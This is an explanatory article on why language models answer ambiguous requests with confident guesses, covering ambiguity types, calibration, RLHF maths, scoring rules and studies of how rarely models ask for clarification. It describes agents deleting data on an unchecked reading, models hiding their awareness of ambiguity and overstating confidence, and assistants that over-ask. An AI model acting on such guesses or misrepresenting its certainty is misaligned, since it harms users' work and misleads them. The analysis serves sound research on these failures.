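# Why language models answer ambiguous requests with confidence, and how helpfulness training contributes

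## Ambiguity, confidence and what it means to train a model to be helpful

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Companies offer these models as chatbots, which reply in words, and as agents, which can also run commands, edit files or send messages through tools that developers have connected to them. Users often write requests that can be read in several ways or that omit something the model needs. The model usually gives a confident answer to one version of the request. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models can often spot an ambiguous question when a prompt tells them to look for ambiguity, but almost always answer the same question outright without that instruction.

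Models also overgeneralise, stating or applying something more widely than the source, evidence or instruction supports. For example, a chatbot might read a trial on forty adults and write "exercise improves sleep", or an agent might treat permission to delete one folder as permission to delete the folder next to it. Researchers want to know whether the training that makes models helpful also causes these habits, and what happens when an agent acts on an unchecked guess.

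### One request in two settings

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers or actions. For example, "delete the old staging data" has at least six. "Staging" could mean a copy of a live system where a team tests changes before customers see them, or a holding area for raw records on their way into a database. "Old" could mean older than a month or left over from the last release, and "delete" could mean erase permanently or move to an archive.

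A user who sends this request to a chatbot is asking how to do the job. The model can answer under one reading, for example by giving a command that empties every table in the test environment. It can ask a clarifying question to establish the intended reading or a missing detail, such as "Do you mean the test environment or the loading area?" It can abstain, by declining or by replying that it doesn't have enough information. Or it can list the readings and give a command for each. If the chatbot guesses wrong, the user still has to copy and run the command, and may first notice that the table names look unfamiliar.

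An agent has the same four options, but when it answers, it deletes the data itself. Listing the readings becomes a plan with alternatives for the user to approve. Because nobody has to copy anything before the deletion happens, a wrong guess may go unnoticed until a colleague looks for the data. However, unlike the chatbot, the agent can list the tables, read their dates and find out whether a backup exists. Checking an assumption against the environment, a source or the user before acting on it is called verification. How much verification happens depends partly on the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and sets when it must ask permission. If the harness halts every deletion until a person approves it, the agent's user is in roughly the same position as the chatbot's user. Without such a stop, the outcome depends entirely on how the model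 reads the request.

Asking for clarification also has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long workplace and programming tasks, notes that questions interrupt the person in charge, delay the work, and reduce users' trust in an agent that keeps asking. The paper's ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks and otherwise continues working. The drawbacks are minimal in a chat, but if someone starts an agent before going into a meeting, one unanswered question can hold up the work for the whole afternoon.

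Studies don't all count the four options in the same way. Su and Cardie had another model label each response as a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer, and a response could have more than one label. They had no label for listing the readings, so a reply that names two possible meanings and answers both counts as "only answered", as does a reply that silently picks one.

### What a request can leave open

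Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions into six types, with a seventh label for any that don't fit. Their examples are factual questions, but the last column of the table gives each type's counterpart in the staging request.

| Type | What is open | Su and Cardie's example | In the staging request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The date or period | "Who was the president?" | Old as of which date? |
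| Identity | Which of several things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Two projects each have a database named "staging" |
| Version | Which form of one and the same thing | "Who played Annie?" (1982, 1999 or 2014) | Two snapshots of one database |
| Scope | Which level or which part | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | The whole environment, one table or some rows |
| Meaning | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation, or the cultural symbol) | Rehearsal copy or loading area |
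| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (US or UK) | The copy on the European server or the American one |

A question can belong to several of the six types at once. None of them covers what the user wants the result for, which people often forget to mention when they delegate work.

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do what the user intends. Pu and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, where each reading leads to a different but potentially complete answer. A task that is underspecified in their strict sense cannot succeed until the agent obtains the missing information. They distinguish four kinds of missing information. The goal may be unclear ("Write the summary", with no audience or length given), or a constraint may be ("List top customers", with no indication of whether to rank them by revenue or by number). The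 request may fail to identify an input ("Use the latest dataset", with no name or location), or it may assume context that the agent lacks ("Send the report to the team", with no indication of which team or whether to use email or chat).

Many requests are both ambiguous and underspecified. "Delete the old staging data" is ambiguous because "staging" has two senses, and underspecified because it gives no cut-off date. Missing details aren't always noticeable. Pu and colleagues made their test items by removing details from complete tasks, and they had to filter out shortened requests that were still complete tasks. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. That makes it a faulty benchmark item, but a person who forgot to type the age range would get the wrong list, with nothing in it to suggest a mistake.

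Plain ignorance is a different problem, although it can produce the same reply. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The question is ambiguous "in the world" because it has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A correct answer is within a model's reach if the model assigns it more than a negligible probability. A model that has learned about both films can reach both answers, so when it replies "Scarlett Johansson" it leaves one out, whereas a model that has learned only about the 2016 film gives the same reply because it is the only correct answer it can reach. Tang and colleagues found that larger models reach more of the correct answers, but that even the strongest one they measured stayed well below the average number of correct answers per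 question.

They use the estimated size of $M(x)$ to choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining. That is sensible for a chatbot, but it doesn't help when a request has two possible readings and the model has only considered one, because then nothing inside the model signals that it should ask. An agent in that position would have to search its environment to find the second "staging" database.

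If helpfulness training teaches models to suppress doubts about what a user meant, it can do so only when the model has a second interpretation available. Otherwise, the mistake comes from what the model learned or failed to learn about the world, and changing the reward would not obviously fix it.

Tang and colleagues also say that a rewording properly resolves an ambiguity only if it has exactly one answer and that answer is a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" meets only the first condition. They treat two rewordings as equivalent if both lead to the same answer. This is useful in practice because an agent doesn't need to ask which reading the user meant when every reading leads to the same action. For example, most of the ambiguity in "old staging data" is gone if the agent searches and finds a single outdated table, with a backup,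 that fits every sense of the phrase.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how sure a model is of an answer, and researchers measure it in several ways that can give different results. The most direct measure uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it assigns 0.6 to "Scarlett" and then 0.98 to "Johansson", the full name has a probability of about 0.59. Researchers can also ask the model to state a number ("how sure are you, from 0 to 100?"), or they can look at its wording. A hedge is wording that signals doubt, such as "I think" or "perhaps", and its absence suggests certainty. The same answer may have a token probability of 0.59, a stated confidence of 90% and the unhedged wording "Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake", which is all that most users see.

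Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model holds at 70%, 70% turn out right. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the rate at which the answers turn out right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher groups answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

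$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Of the first group, 45 are right (75%), and of the second, 26 are right (65%). The gaps are 15 points and 5 points, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The model is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second, and the formula adds the two gaps, whereas a plain average would let them partly cancel. A low error doesn't show that the confidence levels are useful. If the model had given all 100 answers 71% confidence, its error would be zero because 71 were right, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

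All of this takes for granted that each question has one right answer. Go back to the snake, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of the people who ask mean the 2016 film and 40% the 1967 film, while the model is 95% sure of the name in each case. The probability that an answer fits what the user meant is a sum over readings $r$:

$$P(\text{fits}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{right} \mid r)$$

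For "Scarlett Johansson" this comes to $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$. The figure is low almost entirely because the question is ambiguous, and one clarifying question would raise it to 0.95. If the user had specified the 2016 film and the model were only 57% sure who played the part, its confidence would be the same, but asking the user would not help because the model would be unsure of the facts.

A calibration score doesn't distinguish between these cases, and its result for the ambiguous one depends on the answer key. If the key accepts either name, the model is right 95% of the time over many questions like this, so its confidence of 0.57 counts as underconfidence by 38 points. If the key records only the reading the model didn't choose, the model is always wrong, and the same 0.57 counts as gross overconfidence. Neither key measures whether users got the answer they meant. A developer who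 corrected the model using the first key would make matters worse, raising its confidence from 0.57 to 0.95 and removing the only sign of the ambiguity. A confidence figure for an ambiguous question therefore means little until someone specifies whether it is the probability that the answer is true under some reading or the probability that it is the answer this user wanted.

Such questions are common. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a dataset built on ordinary factual questions, and 575 of them were labeled "ambiguous", with an average of about 4.3 distinct readings each.

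### How helpfulness training works

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token. The pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably follow requests. Helpfulness training then rewards responses that people or AI judges consider useful to the user. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022 became the usual template.

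Helpfulness training starts with supervised examples. People write good responses to sample requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. If the writers nearly always answer and rarely ask for clarification, the model learns to answer and ask in the same proportions.

Next, the model produces two or more responses to the same request, and a rater compares them in pairs, picking the better one each time. Developers use comparisons because people agree more easily on which of two responses is better than on a score out of ten. Some developers have an AI model make some of these choices, guided by written principles.

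From these choices the developers build a reward model, which predicts how highly a response would rate and supplies the training signal for the last stage. It assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to response $y$ for request $x$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

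Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this would drive the model into odd text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that came out of the supervised stage, and maximise

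$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \text{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, KL measures how far its output probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that for one ambiguous request, raters prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry turns this into a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. At the optimum of the expression above, training multiplies the reference model's odds of answering rather than asking by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If the reference model was evenly split and $\beta = 1$, the trained model answers 70% of the time, like the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never asks, even though raters preferred a question 30% of the time. If raters had preferred questions by the same margin, the model would almost always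 ask. Theory and experiment are needed to explain why raters might favour guessing.

Correctness rewards are distinct from helpfulness training, though developers often apply both to the same model. The model is rewarded when its answer passes an automatic check, which might compare a number with the known solution or run tests on code, so raters' preferences play no part. But a clarifying question can't pass a unit test either, and a check that accepts only one result treats every task as though it had one reading. This makes it harder to establish whether helpfulness training makes models overconfident, because a finished product has usually been through both kinds of training and its behaviour alone doesn't reveal which one caused the overconfidence.

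### What developers say helpfulness is

Developers included asking questions in their early written descriptions of a helpful assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a helpful assistant to attempt the task concisely and to ask relevant follow-up questions when it needed more information. They treated calibration separately, as part of honesty.

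The same division appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic announced in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The document distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goal behind it and to standards the user wouldn't think to mention. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". In one example, a business has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer then writes in French. The business could have meant to require formality or to require English. If the context doesn't settle which, Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages, which covers both readings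 instead of choosing one. On honesty, Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

Anthropic is just as explicit about the opposite failing. It doesn't want a "hedge-everything" assistant, and it lists needless caveats and asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the things that make an assistant annoying and less useful. It also wants concerns raised before a task begins, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. These are reasonable aims, but the staging request fits two descriptions. It looks like a simple agentic task, where asking a question is a fault, but it is also an irreversible act on an ambiguous instruction, where a careful colleague would ask. People who write training examples or compare responses have to decide repeatedly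 which description applies, and the model learns from those decisions.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version of 27 October 2025 discusses an assistant that misunderstands its task (OpenAI, 2025). In an example close to the staging request, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes the files. OpenAI's remedy is for the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". When the assistant understands the task but may carry it out badly, OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage.

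The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec had the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later revision has the heading "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Stating the assumption is a compromise between guessing silently and asking, because the work goes ahead and the user can still object. It suits a chatbot better than an agent, whose user may read the assumption only after the agent has deleted something. Both this heading and "Express uncertainty" are guidelines, which OpenAI says users and developers can override.

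Both companies' documents describe an assistant that would ask, or at least check, before deleting what might be the wrong data. These documents influence the model only through the training stages described above, which use examples, choices between responses and scores fitted to those choices, so the model may not behave as they describe. Anthropic concedes in the preface to its constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Su and Cardie suggest that current rewards teach models to hide their awareness of ambiguity, although they ran no training experiment that could confirm this.

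## Why a reward can favour guessing: the theory

Su and Cardie suggest that current rewards teach models to hide ambiguity. If so, there must be some reason a guess earns more than a question or an admission of doubt. Possible reasons include how developers grade models, what raters see when they compare two replies, and the mathematics of maximising a reward.

### Right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case that a reward can favour guessing. They study hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from writing it down and zero from leaving a blank, so leaving a blank is never the better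 choice.

The formal version assumes that the grader gives every response either 0 or 1, and gives every abstention 0. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best response. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a given person's birthday. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Accuracy scoring would give each of those answers a 0, the same score as an abstention.

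The argument also depends on such grading being common. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, scores a model's repairs to real software by whether they pass unit tests. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gives "I don't know" partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a false statement.

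Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. Each question would come with a threshold $t$ and the instruction to answer only above that level of confidence, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and at 0.9 it costs 9. At $t = 0$ mistakes are free, as in the ordinary exam. Paying $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentive.

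Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring would affect a developer's choices. They gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as usual and then with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Share right, as usual | Share right, with safeguard | Right minus wrong, as usual | Right minus wrong, with safeguard |
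|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who ranks models by accuracy would drop the safeguard for all four, while one who deducts a point per mistake would keep it. The experiment did not train any models, so it shows an incentive for developers but not how much that incentive contributes to guessing in finished models. Kalai and colleagues argue that it affects finished models because developers optimise benchmark scores throughout development, as they choose data, architectures and algorithms. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

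Some false statements originate in pretraining, before this grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't tell true ones from false ones unless it has read them. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The result assumes that the pretrained model is calibrated. A system that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise abstained would make no such errors, so later training could in principle remove them, and the theory uses grading to explain why many survive. *Are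 Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory names two contributors, a model that cannot retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining, but doesn't separate them empirically.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can only continue text and has no internal record of what it knows, so it cannot tell when to abstain. On this view, better incentives might reduce guessing, but only an external checker could remove its cause. However, "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, so having to continue doesn't force a model to assert anything.

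The 2026 test is also evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov. When the researchers stated a one-point penalty in the question, GPT-5's score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other three models improved too. Abstaining at random would have moved these positive scores towards zero, so the models must have had some usable signal of doubt, though a poor one. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right at least that a new grading scheme doesn't identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

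The theory only partly covers ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error depends only on the prompt and the response, so it doesn't cover this case. However, their proof about abstaining allows for a test-taker who is unsure which grader will mark the answer, and two readings of a question amount to two possible answer keys. If one reading is 60% likely and the other 40%, answering the likelier one scores 0.6 on average, while asking a clarifying question scores zero.

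### Asking against answering

Under that scheme, a clarifying question always scores lower than a guess because the grader ignores what happens after it. Suppose instead that the score includes the rest of the conversation. Pu and colleagues describe an ideal agent that asks when the information is worth more than the interruption. They leave the formal decision theory to future work, but a simple case can be worked out in a few lines.

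A request has two readings. The user means the common one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A right result is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $L$. A question costs $c$ in the same units, and the user's reply settles the reading, after which the model gets the result right. Answering straight away under the common reading is worth $0.6 - 0.4L$, and asking is worth $1 - c$. Asking is therefore better when $1 - c > 0.6 - 0.4L$, which rearranges to

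$$c < 0.4\,(1 + L)$$

If an error is harmless ($L = 0$), the limit is 0.4, so asking a clarifying question is worthwhile only if the inconvenience is less than 40% of the value of a right result. This is roughly the situation of someone who asks a chatbot who voiced the snake in the *Jungle Book*, gets an answer about the wrong film and asks again. If deleting the wrong data does twenty times as much harm as deleting the right data does good, the limit is 8.4.

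An agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0, but the inequality compares only asking with guessing. Under its limit of 8.4, the agent would ask even when $c$ is far greater than the value of the job. Doing nothing beats guessing when $L$ exceeds 1.5, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for a threshold of 0.6, and it beats asking when $c$ exceeds 1. With $L = 20$, the agent should therefore ask if $c$ is less than 1 and otherwise leave the staging data alone, unless leaving the job unfinished also does harm.

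Clarifying questions don't always resolve the ambiguity. Any step that raises the chance of a right result by some amount is worth that amount times $1 + L$, so a question that works only half the time has half the limit, $0.2(1 + L)$. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. Listing the tables in a database takes an agent almost no effort, so even a small risk of error justifies it.

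The weak point is the 60%, because the model has to represent both readings and assign them roughly the right probabilities. If it puts 99% on the common reading, its limit is $0.01(1 + L)$, or 0.21 when $L = 20$, and it may well go ahead with the deletion.

By the calculation so far, a well-informed user would often want the question, but a rater may still choose the direct answer. A rater might compare two replies to "delete the old staging data": a command that empties the test environment, and the question "Do you mean the test environment or the loading area?" The rater sees only this one turn and, like most people, takes "staging" to mean the test environment. The command looks complete and right, so the rater values it at 1. The question looks like a delay, so the rater values it at $-c$, without seeing the good answer that would have followed. The rater picks the command however large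 $L$ is, because the command doesn't look like a mistake.

Suppose that 60% of raters share the common reading and the other 40% recognise the command as wrong and choose the question. Raters then favour the direct answer by 60 to 40, even if $L = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, which make asking worth 0.5 and answering worth $-7.4$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this split into a lead of about 0.41 points for the direct answer. The lead grows if some of the 40% also miss the second meaning.

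How far this describes real raters is an empirical question. Developers could instruct raters in writing to look for a second reading of the request, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents would support. They could also show raters how the conversation continues. Li and colleagues mention that Zhang and others relabel preferences using simulated future turns.

### Loss of spread

Training can also remove the signs of ambiguity from a model's answers even if nobody penalises doubt. Suppose a pretrained model has learned from its training text that people who ask about the snake mean the 2016 film 60% of the time. If someone asks it repeatedly, it names Scarlett Johansson in about 60% of its answers and Sterling Holloway in about 40%.

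Pretraining keeps the proportions there. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. If the model gives "Scarlett Johansson" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1 - q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.85, because the loss is very large each time the other name turns up.

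Now give the model one point whenever its answer matches what the user meant. The expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which rises in a straight line up to $q = 1$. A model that maximises this reward always says "Scarlett Johansson". If it must give a single name, that is sensible, because varying the answer 60–40 would satisfy only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of users. But the token probability of the answer is now close to 1, while the chance that it is the one the user wanted is still 0.6. Anyone who looks for doubt in the token probabilities, or in differences between repeated answers, finds none. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard would let this answer through, since two attempts would agree.

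A model that has learned only about the 2016 film gives the same name with the same certainty. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking specifically who voiced the snake in the 1967 film. A model that has learned about both films but narrowed to one answer will reply "Sterling Holloway", while a model that lacks the knowledge won't. Reward maximisation can also hide factual doubt, since a model split 60–40 between two birth dates will likewise settle on one of them. In that case the user's intention is clear, so the model needs to look up the date instead of asking what the user meant.

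The argument depends heavily on which replies can earn the reward. "Johansson in 2016, Holloway in 1967" contains the right answer under either reading. If the grader accepts that reply, it earns 1 point, compared with an average of 0.6 for the single name, and a reward maximiser would learn to list the readings. The spread across readings disappears when the grader insists on one short answer, or on one finished state of a database. Most developers also add the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which stops short of pure maximisation.

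### Amplification

That penalty limits the loss of spread, but it can still leave a moderate preference with a large effect. To find the general form of the optimum, with $\beta$ again the strength of the penalty, one sets the derivative for each response's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

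A response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and divided by $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model hedges in 20% of its replies to some request, unhedged replies score one point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The unhedged replies then have a weight of $0.8 \times e^{2} = 5.91$ and the hedged ones a weight of 0.2, so the hedged share falls from 20% to $0.2/6.11$, or about 3%. This happens even though a one-point lead means that raters still chose the hedged reply in 27% of comparisons.

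Even with a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, the hedged share falls to 8.4%. That is below both the 20% in the reference model and the 27% among the raters, because the formula multiplies the two sets of odds.

The starting probability matters just as much for clarifying questions. If the reference model asks one in every thousand replies, then at $\beta = 0.5$ a question needs a reward lead of about 3.5 points to make up half of the replies. Raters would have to prefer the question 97% of the time. Supervised examples that almost never contain a question could therefore keep a model from asking, even if most raters later favour questions.

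The argument so far assumes that unhedged replies score higher, without explaining why. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) supports this assumption for at least one kind of confidence, finding that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that rewarding verbosity and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications. The formula describes an exact optimum, which a real training run of limited length may not reach, so the percentages show how strong the effect could be and don't predict any product's behaviour.

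### What a proper scoring rule repairs

If a reward encourages overstated confidence, developers can try rewarding accurate statements of confidence instead. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what happened. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that they actually believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

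$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence now makes the expected score worse. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40.

The Brier score is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' exam. Take the version that pays 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a mistake, and draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$ earns on average

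$$\int_0^q o\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \frac{1+o}{2} - \frac{(q-o)^2}{2}$$

The last term is half the Brier score, so rewarding calibration amounts to averaging an exam's score over every possible threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes a similar correspondence in one of its training methods. The other term adds a reward for correct answers. A training reward needs something like it, because with the Brier score alone, a model could deliberately name the wrong voice actor for the snake, state its confidence as 0% and get a perfect score.

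A proper scoring rule doesn't by itself reward asking. For the request with a 60–40 split, even the best statement of confidence leaves an expected penalty of $p(1-p) = 0.24$. A clarifying question could reduce this to nearly zero, because the model would be almost sure to answer correctly after the user's reply. The score includes this improvement only if developers let the conversation continue and score the final answer. If they score only a single turn, the question contains no probability to score, so they have to choose a score for it.

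Even over several turns, the Brier score doesn't account for the harm a mistake does or the inconvenience of a question. It treats naming the wrong actor and choosing the wrong database alike, so a perfectly calibrated agent could delete the data and accurately report that it was 60% sure. Li and colleagues therefore reward asking separately. Their model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query. Someone has to label the queries as ambiguous or clear before training.

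### Raters and answer keys

Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing whenever the reward depends only on accuracy, whether or not human raters are involved. This applies to unit tests, mathematical answer keys and a developer's choice between two finished models based on their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues in fact list RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. The loss of spread in a model's answers is equally general, because it results from maximising any reward that is given for only one reading of a request.

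Raters who see only one turn are a problem for helpfulness training in particular, because its reward depends on someone's impression of a reply. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) similarly separates explanations based on accuracy scoring from those based on RLHF, and in the second group it mentions that raters prefer responses that agree with them. An answer that adopts the rater's own reading of an ambiguous request agrees with them in this sense. The amplification formula holds for any reward with a KL penalty, but it can only amplify a preference that is already in the reward. A unit test scores only the code, so "I think this fixes it" and "This fixes it" get the same score, whereas a person or an AI judge may score them differently.

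These explanations predict different things. If accuracy grading is the main cause, models trained only with correctness rewards should guess as readily as models trained on preferences, and credit for abstaining should reduce the guessing. If raters are the main cause, guessing and unhedged wording should increase during preference training and decrease when raters can see how the conversation continues. If a model guessed just as often before either kind of reward was used, that would point to pretraining or the supervised examples as the cause.

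## Experiments on ambiguous questions: answering, asking and abstaining

Researchers test how finished models treat ambiguity by giving them ambiguous questions and sorting the replies. Su and Cardie did this with their 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear, and ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. They had each model answer the questions and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether each question was ambiguous. They used another model, GPT-5-nano, to label the answers and count how many contained a clarifying question. They ran the models with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

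### How often the models asked

Without the passages, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered between 86% and 93%. On average, the models asked for clarification in 1.2% of their replies to these questions, ranging from 0.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 4.9% for Claude Haiku. With the passages, the average fell to 0.4%.

Some of these few requests for clarification had little to do with ambiguity. Claude Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4% for Haiku, and 2.8% for Qwen against 1.9% for ambiguous questions). Claude Sonnet showed the clearest difference in the expected direction, asking about 2.3% of ambiguous questions and 0.2% of clear ones, but this amounts to about thirteen requests against one.

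The labels are imperfect. A reply should count as "only answered" if it answers without refusing or asking anything. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked for clarification 0.3% of the time, so at least 99.2% of its replies should have this label. The paper reports 91.7%, so GPT-5-nano must have labeled about one reply in thirteen inconsistently. Even if all of those replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would still have asked for clarification less than a tenth of the time.

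The setup also discouraged the models from asking clarifying questions, because the prompt told them to answer and nobody was there to reply. Chatbot users don't usually tell the model to answer their question, though they do expect an answer.

Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the retrieved passages as a sign that the question is answerable. This would be a reasonable inference for clear questions, where passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67%. But if someone asks who voiced the snake in the *Jungle Book* and the retrieved passage covers only the 2016 film, the passage makes it easier to answer for that film without making it more likely that the user meant that film.

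Asking what the user meant would have helped these models, but they would still have made many errors. When Su and Cardie gave GPT-4.1 the rewritten questions, each of which specifies a single reading, it answered only 55% correctly without passages. At that accuracy, if a question has four equally likely readings, guessing one without asking gives a correct answer to the question the user meant about 14% of the time. Asking a clarifying question raises this to 55%, which still leaves the user with a wrong answer almost half the time.

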